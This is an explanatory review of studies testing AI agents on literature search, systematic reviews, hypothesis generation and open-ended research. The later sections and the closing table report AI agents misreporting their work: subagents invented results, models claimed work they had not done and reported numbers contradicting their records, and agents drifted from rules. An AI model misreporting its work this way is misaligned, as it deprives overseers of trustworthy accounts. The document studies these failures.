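To test OpenScholar, its developers had twelve doctoral students and postdocs in computer science, physics and biomedicine write 108 questions and answer them, spending nearly an hour on each. Sixteen experts then compared those answers with OpenScholar's. Twelve of the experts had also written answers, but none judged answers to their own questions.

The table gives the verdicts alongside the automatic citation score on the same 108 questions. The judges gave the organisation marks, which are out of 5.

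| System | Preferred to the expert | Tie | Expert preferred | Organisation | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 32% | 14% | 54% | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| OpenScholar, small model | 51% | 12% | 37% | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| OpenScholar, GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% | 4.5 | 37.5 |

Asai and colleagues analysed 59 of the judges' written explanations. Coverage was the most common deciding factor (29%), followed by relevance (23%) and organisation (12%). Only 9% mentioned citations. Judges complained that OpenScholar sometimes cited outdated papers or overlooked more representative ones.

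OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the experts', which might have made them look more thorough. To test this, the developers had GPT-4o shorten 50 of them to about the length of a human answer. Judges still preferred the shortened answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, so length does not explain the result.

The judges' preferences did not follow citation accuracy closely. They liked the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar much better than the small-model version, although the GPT-4o version's citations scored lower. GPT-4o without search got the highest marks for organisation but provided almost no usable citations. Judges spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to check the sources of two long answers.

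The OpenScholar study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026 with similar headline figures. The researchers stress that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature (Nature Asia, 2026). According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), OpenScholar has since led to other tools, including DR Tulu, which searches in several steps, and the report writer in Asta.

### Deep-research tools against full reviews

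Agents do less well when the task is a literature review. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 researchers with experience writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. The researchers compared pairs of anonymous drafts on the same topic, making about 3,000 judgments in total. The drafts came from plain language models, commercial deep-research tools and human writers.

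The AI systems won only 208 of their 904 decisive matches against human drafts, or 23.0%. GPT-5.2 with search did best of the AI systems. OpenAI's Deep Research ranked below Claude Opus 4.5 used as a plain language model.

Zhao and colleagues rated the systems on a scale like the Elo ratings used for chess players. GPT-5.2 trailed the human drafts by only 29 points on how well citations supported claims, but by 180 on structure and 249 on suggestions for further research. Under the usual Elo formula, the human drafts would win about 54% of comparisons on citations and about 81% on suggestions for further research. The experts mainly complained that AI drafts read like efficient bibliographies, listing relevant work without explaining how the parts of a field fit together or which open questions mattered.

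These judgments, too, are better evidence of usefulness than of accuracy. Pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time on which draft was more useful overall, but only 56% on which one supported its claims better. Language models were poor substitutes for the expert judges. One rated the human drafts far below GPT-5.2's on every measure.

Yang and colleagues report almost the opposite result for DeepSurvey. In a blind comparison, experts preferred its surveys to human-written ones in 83.3% of cases for overall quality and in every case for depth. The system reads full papers, groups them by theme and compares them within each group, which addresses the weakness in structure that Zhao and colleagues found. However, DeepSurvey's developers ran the test themselves and collected only 24 judgments. The larger study deserves more weight as a guide to deep-research tools, though newer models have overtaken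 the ones it tested. Despite the experts' preference for DeepSurvey, a language model rated over 40% of its citations irrelevant to the claims they accompanied.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a survey helps an agent do research. They asked a coding agent to improve a method for solving physics equations, with a survey as its only literature. With DeepSurvey's survey, the agent's error was 1.5%, compared with 6.5% with a human-written survey and 12.9% with none. The best published methods had an error of 3.8%. The result is promising but needs repeating, because this was a single task and the figures are the best of three runs.

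Another way to judge a report is to list what experts would expect it to contain. *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026) took 9,430 yes-or-no criteria from articles by experts and applied them to reports on 132 tasks. The strongest systems met fewer than half of the criteria. In *ResearchQA* (2025), the best deep-research system fully met 48% of the criteria about limitations, 49% of those about comparisons and under 11% of those about citations. Such tests can be too strict, because a good report may approach the topic differently from the article used to write the criteria. But they reveal omissions that a judge comparing two drafts could miss.

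### Systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find every study that meets criteria set in advance, and often pools their results. Doctors and health agencies rely on these reviews, many of which take over a year. Reviewers search databases, screen the studies they find for relevance, extract data from those they keep and assess each one's risk of bias. Because screening and extraction have fairly clear right answers, researchers can measure errors in both.

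Sensitivity is the share of relevant studies that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant ones that it rejects. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) tested a workflow called otto-SR on 32,357 search results from five published reviews. The workflow had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level researchers.

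Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts and 100 of them are relevant. At those rates, the outcome would be:

| Screener | Relevant studies kept | Relevant studies lost | Irrelevant studies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 97 | 3 | 103 |
| Human researchers | 82 | 18 | 93 |

About half of the abstracts that either screener keeps are irrelevant, even though both specificities are close to 98%, because irrelevant abstracts outnumber relevant ones 49 to 1. Each percentage point of specificity lost lets through 49 more irrelevant abstracts, while each point of sensitivity lost means missing one more relevant study. Someone will probably discard an irrelevant study when reading it in full, but a missed study may never come up again. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally, so a screener that rejected everything would be 98% accurate.

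The size of otto-SR's advantage depends on which human reviewers it is compared with. By other estimates, a single reviewer misses about 13% of relevant studies, and two who discuss their disagreements miss about 3%. In this example, a pair that good would miss as few studies as otto-SR. The test also treated the original reviews' decisions as correct, so it counted an error whenever otto-SR kept a study that the original reviewers had wrongly rejected.

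A separate test supports the same conclusion. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models on material from 23 Cochrane medical reviews. On a development set of 800 abstracts, the best sensitivity was 100% for a model and 77.5% for a person. The best precision, meaning the share of kept abstracts that were relevant, was 92.7% for a model. Precision would be lower in a real search, where most abstracts are irrelevant, because the development set was balanced between relevant and irrelevant ones. A screener with perfect sensitivity and 92.7% precision on a balanced set wrongly keeps about 8% of irrelevant abstracts. If a search returned 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 were relevant, that screener would keep nearly 390 irrelevant ones, and its precision would fall to about 21%.

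otto-SR also did well at data extraction. Across 4,495 data points from 495 studies, it was 93.1% accurate and the human researchers were 79.7% accurate. Reviewers who did not know the source of each answer had settled the correct values, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one for screening. For risk of bias, its agreement with the reference judgments was 0.98 and 0.95 on two standard checklists, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.74 on a third.

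Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 search results. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with the 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra studies may be newer. Pooled effects became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. Two people had verified the data behind these pooled effects, so the results show what the workflow can do under supervision.

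### What human checking adds

None of these studies compared the same literature agent with and without a person steering its search, so they don't measure how much that guidance helps. The closest evidence comes from people who used a model's suggestions or checked its findings.

In the user study for *SciDaSynth*, researchers extracted data from papers with help from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They worked faster than with a baseline tool and were about as accurate, but accuracy was below 90% with both tools, even though the questions were simple. Having a person involved therefore did not guarantee correct data.

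FutureHouse's experiments with ContraCrow, a version of PaperQA2 that looks for contradictions between papers, suggest that human checks could be made more reliable by having the checker read the source before seeing the agent's verdict, so that the agent can't influence that reading. Experts reviewed 100 claims that ContraCrow had flagged as contradicted and agreed with 70% of its verdicts. But they had seen its reasoning, and Skarlinski and colleagues worried that this might have influenced them. In a second test, experts got the same passages as ContraCrow without its reasoning. They agreed with one another on 76% of claims and with ContraCrow on 60%. The second test also included claims that ContraCrow had not flagged, so the 70% and 60% are not directly comparable.

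## Choosing a question and a hypothesis

Once researchers know from a literature search what others have found, they have to decide what to find out next. A language model can write hundreds of hypotheses for very little money, but a single laboratory experiment may take weeks, so the main difficulty is picking the few hypotheses worth testing.

### How Co-Scientist works

Google's Co-Scientist starts from a research goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. The goal can be a sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. A supervisor agent turns it into criteria for judging hypotheses and divides the computing time among six other kinds of agent. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe what each one does:

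- Generation agents search the web, read papers and write the first hypotheses. Sometimes they simulate a debate among experts and keep the idea that comes out of it.
- Reflection agents act as referees. A quick review without any searching discards the obviously flawed ideas. The rest get a full review with a literature search, and a further check that breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and examines each one separately.
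- Proximity agents measure how similar the hypotheses are, which helps to remove duplicates.
- Ranking agents run a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs.
- Evolution agents write new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or repairing the leading ones. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision cannot replace a good idea.
- Meta-review agents look for complaints that keep recurring in the reviews and debates, and add them to the other agents' instructions. At the end they write an overview for the scientist.

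In the published tests, all of these agents ran on Gemini 2.0. The model did not change during a run, so the system could learn only through the text that the meta-review agents added to the prompts.

The tournament uses Elo ratings. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200. In a match, a language model compares two hypotheses and names the better one, after a simulated debate of several turns if both rank highly. The winner then takes points from the loser, and takes more of them if the win was unexpected. For hypotheses A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

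E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and A's new rating is R_A + K(S_A − E_A). Here S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K is the most that a rating can change in one match.

Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1,200 beats one rated 1,400, and K is 32, a common value in chess. The new hypothesis had an expected score of 0.24, so it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and rises to 1,224. The other hypothesis loses the same number of points and falls to 1,376. If the higher-rated hypothesis had won, it would have gained only about 8 points, and the new one would have lost about 8.

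A high rating therefore means that the system's own language model repeatedly favors a hypothesis in debates, which doesn't show that the hypothesis is true. Gottweis and colleagues found that these ratings rose the longer Co-Scientist ran, across 203 research goals. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, the same judge ended up rating Co-Scientist's hypotheses higher than the experts' own best guesses.

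The evidence from human experts is weaker. On 11 of those goals, experts ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, close to the 2.5 expected from random ranking. The reviews that feed the tournament may also be unreliable. In one of the developers' tests, a correct solution got a better review than an incorrect one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the meta-review agent's feedback raised this to about 60%.

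### What the scientists contribute

Google built Co-Scientist for human-guided runs. Scientists write the goal and can add constraints, such as which drugs or laboratory methods to consider. While the system works, they can change the goal, review hypotheses, or enter their own in the tournament. When it finishes, they read the top-ranked hypotheses and decide what to test.

None of this takes long. For the leukaemia study, Gottweis and colleagues report that an expert clinician spent less than an hour on the initial prompt, and that the final review and selection took about three hours. The other two studies needed similar amounts of time. Researchers can also give the system very little guidance during a run. The liver fibrosis researchers told PsyPost (*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*) that they had given the system a single prompt for the data in their paper.

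The few hours include deciding which problem to work on and which candidates get laboratory time, the decisions where mistakes matter most. Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin both emphasise that a scientist would always be involved. Google DeepMind (2026) has since announced a version of Co-Scientist for individual researchers, called Hypothesis Generation.

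### The laboratory tests

Gottweis and colleagues report three tests in *Nature* in May 2026. In two of them, experts rejected most of the leading proposals before anyone ran an experiment.

| Test | Leading proposals shown to experts | Taken to the laboratory | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, first round | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia, drugs with no earlier evidence | A ranked list | 3 | 1 |
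| Liver fibrosis | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Bacterial gene transfer | Top-ranked hypothesis compared with an unpublished finding | None, since the experiments already existed | Matched |

In the leukaemia work, researchers looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The developers restricted Co-Scientist to a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. Oncologists then chose five of its top 30 candidates for this disease, based largely on how each drug was likely to act on the cancer cells. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish, but pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not.

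It's hard to judge whether three out of five is a high success rate, because nobody tested the 25 rejected candidates, or five drugs that the oncologists had picked without the system. For the same reason, there is no way to tell how much of the result is due to Co-Scientist and how much to the oncologists.

For the second round, the developers asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory, and gave the system no feedback. Experts still chose which three to test. Only KIRA6 worked well. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line, KG-1a, at 10 nanomolar, while halving the growth of a non-cancerous comparison line took 180 nanomolar. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that this 18-fold difference could provide a safety margin for treatment.

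The results for the other three leukaemia lines are less encouraging. One needed 144 nanomolar, close to the figure for the healthy cells, and the other two needed 870 and 1,750. In those two, a dose large enough to slow the cancer would harm the healthy cells more than the cancer cells. The developers suggest that KIRA6 may suit only leukaemias whose cells resemble stem cells, but this idea would need further testing.

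They also tested seven drug combinations the system suggested. The drugs mostly strengthened each other's effect in one cell line, but the results were mixed in another, where some drugs worked against each other. All of these are early results in cell lines, and many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish later fail in patients.

Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue in the liver. The scientists asked for hypotheses about epigenetic changes, which are chemical changes that turn genes up or down without altering the DNA sequence. DeepLearning.AI's summary *AI Co-Scientist* reports that experts chose 3 of 15 top-ranked proposals. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced scarring in small clusters of lab-grown human liver tissue without poisoning the cells. One of the two drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the US to treat cancer.

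The third test concerned pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell, but to get into a bacterium it also needs a tail, which it takes from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London wanted to know why the same cf-PICIs turn up in so many bacterial species. They had found, but not yet published, that the shells can attach to tails from many different phages and that each kind of tail lets them enter different hosts. When they put the question to Co-Scientist, it took two days to answer, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding.

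The earlier preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), compares those two days with roughly ten years of human research. This comparison makes the system look better than it should, because the researchers spent much of the decade discovering that there was something to explain and then doing the experiments to prove the explanation. Co-Scientist received a well-posed question from people who already knew it had an answer, and it did not prove its explanation.

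### Were the hypotheses new?

Critics soon questioned how much of this was original. New Scientist reported in 2025 that a 2023 paper by the Imperial group had described how these elements take tails from phages, and that the paper was part of Co-Scientist's input. José Penadés, who leads the group, replied that the pieces had all been published but were scattered, and that the system had put them together. I think both accounts can be true. The system made a real connection, but a smaller one than "unpublished discovery" suggests.

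Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told New Scientist that the fibrosis drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. A similar objection applies to the leukaemia drugs, because binimetinib had already shown little effect in a mid-stage clinical trial in patients with advanced leukaemia. Gottweis and colleagues answer that Co-Scientist proposed a different use, as part of the first treatment for newly diagnosed patients. That is a new hypothesis, but their cell experiments did not test it.

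The case for KIRA6's novelty is stronger. Other researchers had studied the drug's target in this leukaemia, but not with this drug. Co-Scientist's own review said this and rated the idea moderately novel.

Its novelty judgments depend heavily on searching. When the developers gave the reflection agent ideas from published papers, it rated their novelty at 6.1 out of 10 on average without a search tool and 2.4 with one. The search still misses some work because the system relies on open-access papers and rarely finds negative results, which scientists often leave unpublished. It could easily propose something that another laboratory has already tried and abandoned.

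### A laboratory meeting with agents

In the Virtual Lab, a person holds meetings with a team of AI agents. Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, used it to look for nanobodies that would bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Nanobodies are small fragments of the antibodies that llamas and their relatives make.

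The human researcher set the goal and wrote the agenda for each meeting. An agent acting as principal investigator picked the rest of the team: an immunologist, a machine-learning specialist and a computational biologist. Another agent acted as a critic. In team meetings, each agent commented in turn over several rounds, and the principal investigator then summed up and made a decision. For narrower jobs such as writing code, one agent worked with only the critic. The researcher could also run the same meeting several times and have an agent merge the best parts of the answers.

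The agents made several real scientific choices. They decided to design nanobodies rather than full-sized antibodies, and to modify four known nanobodies rather than design new ones from scratch. They also chose one program to suggest mutations, a second to predict how the altered nanobody would bind to the virus's spike protein, and a third to estimate how tightly it would bind.

The team's workflow produced 92 nanobody designs, which human scientists then made and tested. Over 90% were soluble, a minimum requirement for use. Two showed improved binding to the recent variants JN.1 or KP.3 while still binding strongly to the original virus's spike. This low success rate is still useful, because testing 92 proteins is manageable and such a project needs only a few leads. Binding does not show that a nanobody would stop an infection.

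The human researcher wrote only about 1% of the words in the project, but word count is a poor measure of influence. The researcher wrote all of the agendas, and a one-line agenda item can set the topic of a meeting that runs to several thousand words. The laboratory results also don't show how much the agents' discussions contributed apart from the design programs, which human scientists had built and which were already in wide use.

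### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared human and machine ideas for research on language models under equal conditions. The laboratory tests of Co-Scientist and the Virtual Lab did not include such a comparison. Si and colleagues recruited 49 experts to write one proposal each, and had an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same seven topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the prose would not reveal the author. Seventy-nine experts then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

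The AI proposals came in two sets. For one, the agent ranked its own ideas and submitted those it ranked highest. For the other, one of the researchers chose from the agent's ideas by hand.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
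| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, and this result held up under several statistical tests. The ideas that the AI selected scored barely higher overall than the human ideas, and most of the advantage appeared only when a person chose among the AI ideas. The human ideas may not have been the experts' best. Most of the writers came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they ranked it around the middle of their past ideas.

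The agent also repeated itself. It generated about 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Past a certain point, generating more ideas mostly produced duplicates.

A year later the group tested whether the scores predicted the quality of the finished research. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each a human or AI idea from the first study. Each expert spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. They could adjust details such as the choice of dataset, but had to keep the central method. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

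The AI ideas' average overall score fell from about 5.4 to 3.4, while the human ideas' score fell only from about 4.6 to 4.0. The AI ideas also lost significantly more on novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, but with 43 projects that lead could be chance, so it is less certain than the AI ideas' larger drop.

Reviewers of a finished paper can see things that are not visible in a proposal, such as whether the method beats a simple alternative and how much computing it needs. The AI proposals seem to have sounded more promising than they were. This matters for any system that ranks hypotheses by having a model read them, as Co-Scientist does, because the model judges the same kind of text that misled the experts. The ideas came from a 2024 model, and newer models may well have narrowed the gap, but I would still want to see the execution study repeated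 before trusting scores given to proposals alone.

### Ideas that copy existing work

Some AI-written proposals that appear novel are copied from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 50 AI-written research proposals to 13 experts and asked them to look for earlier work with the same content. The experts judged that 24% of the proposals paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one, without giving credit. Software that looks for matching text did not detect the copying because the wording was new.

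Reviewers in an ordinary study or at a conference start by assuming that an idea is the author's own. They would notice that a proposal follows an existing paper step by step in different terms only if they knew that paper. A high novelty score may therefore mean only that the reviewer had not read the source. For someone using one of these systems, an hour spent searching for the source of a promising idea is probably more useful than another round of automated scoring.

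### Judging which proposal is better

If models could judge proposals as well as experienced researchers, a person would not need to select them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Researchers often disagree about which of two proposals is better. Before discussion, they agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than expected by chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgments in which they said they had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

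The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models did about as well as guessing. Fable 5 agreed 69% of the time on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 runs out of 20, so small differences between models mean little. Still, there is no sign here that the large gains models have made elsewhere carry over to this kind of judgment.

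One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance, estimating that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 worked briefly and without web search. This is a good reason to read the result as a measure of quick judgment. A deeper problem is that the test treats the researchers' preferences as correct. Si and colleagues found that expert opinions of a written proposal can change a lot once someone carries it out, so a model that disagrees with the experts might occasionally be right.

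Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature up to 2025 and collected over 90,000 proposals in four research areas. They then compared the proposals with what researchers in those areas published in 2026, rather than asking for opinions. The models matched the broad directions well but the specific approaches far less well. A proposal could be excellent without matching anything published, so the comparison measures how closely models follow a field more than how good their ideas are.

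Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. In Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), a model designs a series of experiments on a given machine-learning problem, and a separate coding agent carries them out, so the model's own programming ability does not affect the result. *TasteVal* measures how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert on each task, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. Because there were only eight tasks, the size of the computing advantage is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 times.

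Political science shows the same split. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. A likely reason is that someone designing an experiment on a fixed problem can see within hours or days whether the score went up, whereas a field can take years to learn whether a question was worth asking.

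## Running open-ended experiments on a computer

Once researchers have a hypothesis, they must run experiments and decide what to do when these fail. In computer science, an agent can do all of this itself because the experiments are programs. But open-ended research has no fixed test score to show whether a change helped. Someone has to decide what evidence would settle the question, whether a bad result means the idea is wrong or only that the test was flawed, and when to start again.

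### The shadow evaluations

The most detailed evidence comes from the two shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues. They used two unpublished papers, both submitted to NeurIPS 2026, so that the agents could not look up the answers. They chose the papers' authors as graders because these researchers had already spent months on the same questions.

One question was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" (its stable patterns of behaviour) into separate traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The other concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data without fresh training. Their accuracy can drop unnoticed when new data differ from the examples they work from. The agent had to design an alarm that detects such a drop without the correct answers and ignores harmless changes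 in the data.

The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Besides the six days and $3,000 of model use, each agent had separate credit for graphics processors. It could also consult its own reviewing subagent and three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened only to fix the scaffold bug, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite.

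| Authors' grades | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

### How one run went wrong

The TabPFN agent began with sensible ideas, several of them close to the human authors' early approaches. It looked for warning signs inside the model, such as changes in which examples the model attended to. Within fourteen hours it had tried and rejected six approaches, with more than 100 hours left. Most of its tests used real tables that it had altered artificially. Only the final set of experiments used data that had shifted in the real world.

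The agent then committed to a negative result about 40 hours earlier than planned. In its paper, it argued that signals from inside the model gave no advantage and recommended a general-purpose test instead.

From then on the agent worked diligently, but its paper was weak. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. When a replication on a second model seemed to overturn the paper's main finding, it checked the statistics and found an error. It went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, each ending in "Weak Reject", and stopped with three and a half hours left. After the extension it submitted a final draft with 59% of its model budget unspent.

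Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, had also found that these signals do not work, so the agent may have been right to drop each of them. But it should not have concluded from a handful of failures that nothing inside the model could help, an inference Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. The test it recommended closely resembled published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.76 on artificial shifts but only 0.60 on real ones.

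The Personas agent settled even faster. It had planned about 42 hours of exploration covering three methods, but stopped after five hours, having seen some basic positive results from the first. A later comparison with a rival method overturned its main claim. Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so each hasty rejection left them with a less interesting one.

### Why criticism did not lead to repair

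Kirgis and colleagues group the problems into five failure modes:

- Poor judgement of the standard. The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data and treated the results as substantial findings.
- Uncreative responses to failure. When a test went badly, they narrowed the claim instead of designing a better test or reframing the question.
- Failure to backtrack. They reran individual experiments but never abandoned a whole approach and started again.
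- Poor awareness of resources. Both spent less than half their model budget. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper.
- Instruction drift. They gradually stopped following rules they had earlier acknowledged. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review.

These categories overlap, and the coauthors disagree about the underlying cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

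In fifteen rounds of reviewing their own work, the agents never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. A lack of criticism therefore cannot explain why they failed. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, objected that its five main traits seemed hand-picked, a complaint the agent had already made in its final self-review.

The reviews listed serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The verdicts were also too lenient, since "Weak Reject" suggests that a paper needs improvement, while the human graders saw little worth saving. Both agents gave too much credit to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and they cited its verdict in their final reports. Adding a caveat is also much quicker than adding a new dataset, and the agents kept qualifying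 their claims until they could call the papers honest. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's frank account of its limitations but still gave it the lowest possible score.

The task may have encouraged this, because the agents had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had made no progress. The study also does not show that AI reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

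A stricter form of review did lead to repairs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026). An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own questions about societal problems, studied them with open data and wrote five papers. Fujimura reported all five. Claude Opus 5.5 then reran each study from its records, confirmed that it could recompute the results, and found problems of interpretation that the agent then fixed. Another model had criticised the candidate questions before the research began, and in every run this changed how the agent measured or compared things. Criticism is easy to act on at that stage because there is no finished work to defend.

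Other AI reviewers judged Fujimura's papers to be at or near workshop level, but no human expert graded them, and workshops have lower standards than the main NeurIPS conference. The result also does not show that better reviewing would have rescued the shadow evaluations, because correcting an interpretation is easier than replacing a failed research design.

### What the agents managed unaided

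The agents were better engineers than the research team had expected. Before the runs, nine of eleven coauthors predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. Apart from the scaffold bug, this did not happen. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, managed hundreds of hours of GPU time, and supplied code to reproduce every result.

The literature reviews impressed both graders, although the agents' papers cited far fewer sources than the human papers (36 against 69 for TabPFN, and 16 against 52 for Personas). The agents also produced a few minor but interesting findings. In the Personas run, for example, training a model to imitate only the style of a misaligned AI did not make it behave badly more generally.

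Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, by which they mean deceiving the reviewer with an attractive but unsupported result. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. One agent made a security mistake by saving an access token in its code repository.

### How much two papers can show

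Two papers are a small sample, and both graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach to the question. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), two of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself. According to the study, some of the core team consider runaway self-improvement unlikely in the near future. They recruited coauthors who disagreed with them and published the reviews.

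Bias probably does not explain the rejections, because anyone can check the artificial data, the unspent budget and the extra pages. Bias could more easily have affected the diagnosis, since "lack of creativity" is one of several ways to interpret the logs.

A more serious objection is that the test measured the scaffold as well as the model. Eleven of the twelve coauthors surveyed thought a stronger scaffold would or might turn a failed run into at least a moderate success. An outside expert quoted in Nature's *AI isn’t ready to research itself* (2026), which Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) carried in Chinese, thought tighter constraints would fix some of the problems. The bug also forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and 5 in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time.

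The team tested this objection by rerunning the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped early, the software gave it a fresh review and restarted it. This agent did find data with a real-world shift, a clear improvement. But it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left for testing its best candidate at scale or writing. It again reported a negative result with no new contribution.

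The rerun makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the problems, though a much better scaffold might still do better. More rules would probably not be enough, because the original agents already had a rule requiring 48 hours of exploration before writing, and a subagent could waive it.

*Real science is harder than benchmarks* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test in the natural sciences. As Kirgis and colleagues describe it, specialised research agents wrote full papers, and experts compared these with published originals written by other people. Because the originals were already published, an agent might have seen the answer beforehand.

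### Newer models and open problems

Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with newer models. The closest test of such models so far is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these studies. They also set out the conditions a successful paper would have to meet.

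Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems. They received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. They had no time limit, and the software relaunched them up to five times if their work was incomplete. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. The table gives counts out of 15 papers for each of the six proprietary models.

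| Model | Passed every integrity check | Claimed work that it had not done | Reported numbers that contradicted its records | Met at least 90% of the scientist's success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

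The latest models report their work far more honestly than slightly older ones, but they have improved less at doing what the scientists asked. The standard is strict, since a single failed item disqualifies a paper, and 128 of the papers had inadequate files or records. But 83 also missed a scientific target.

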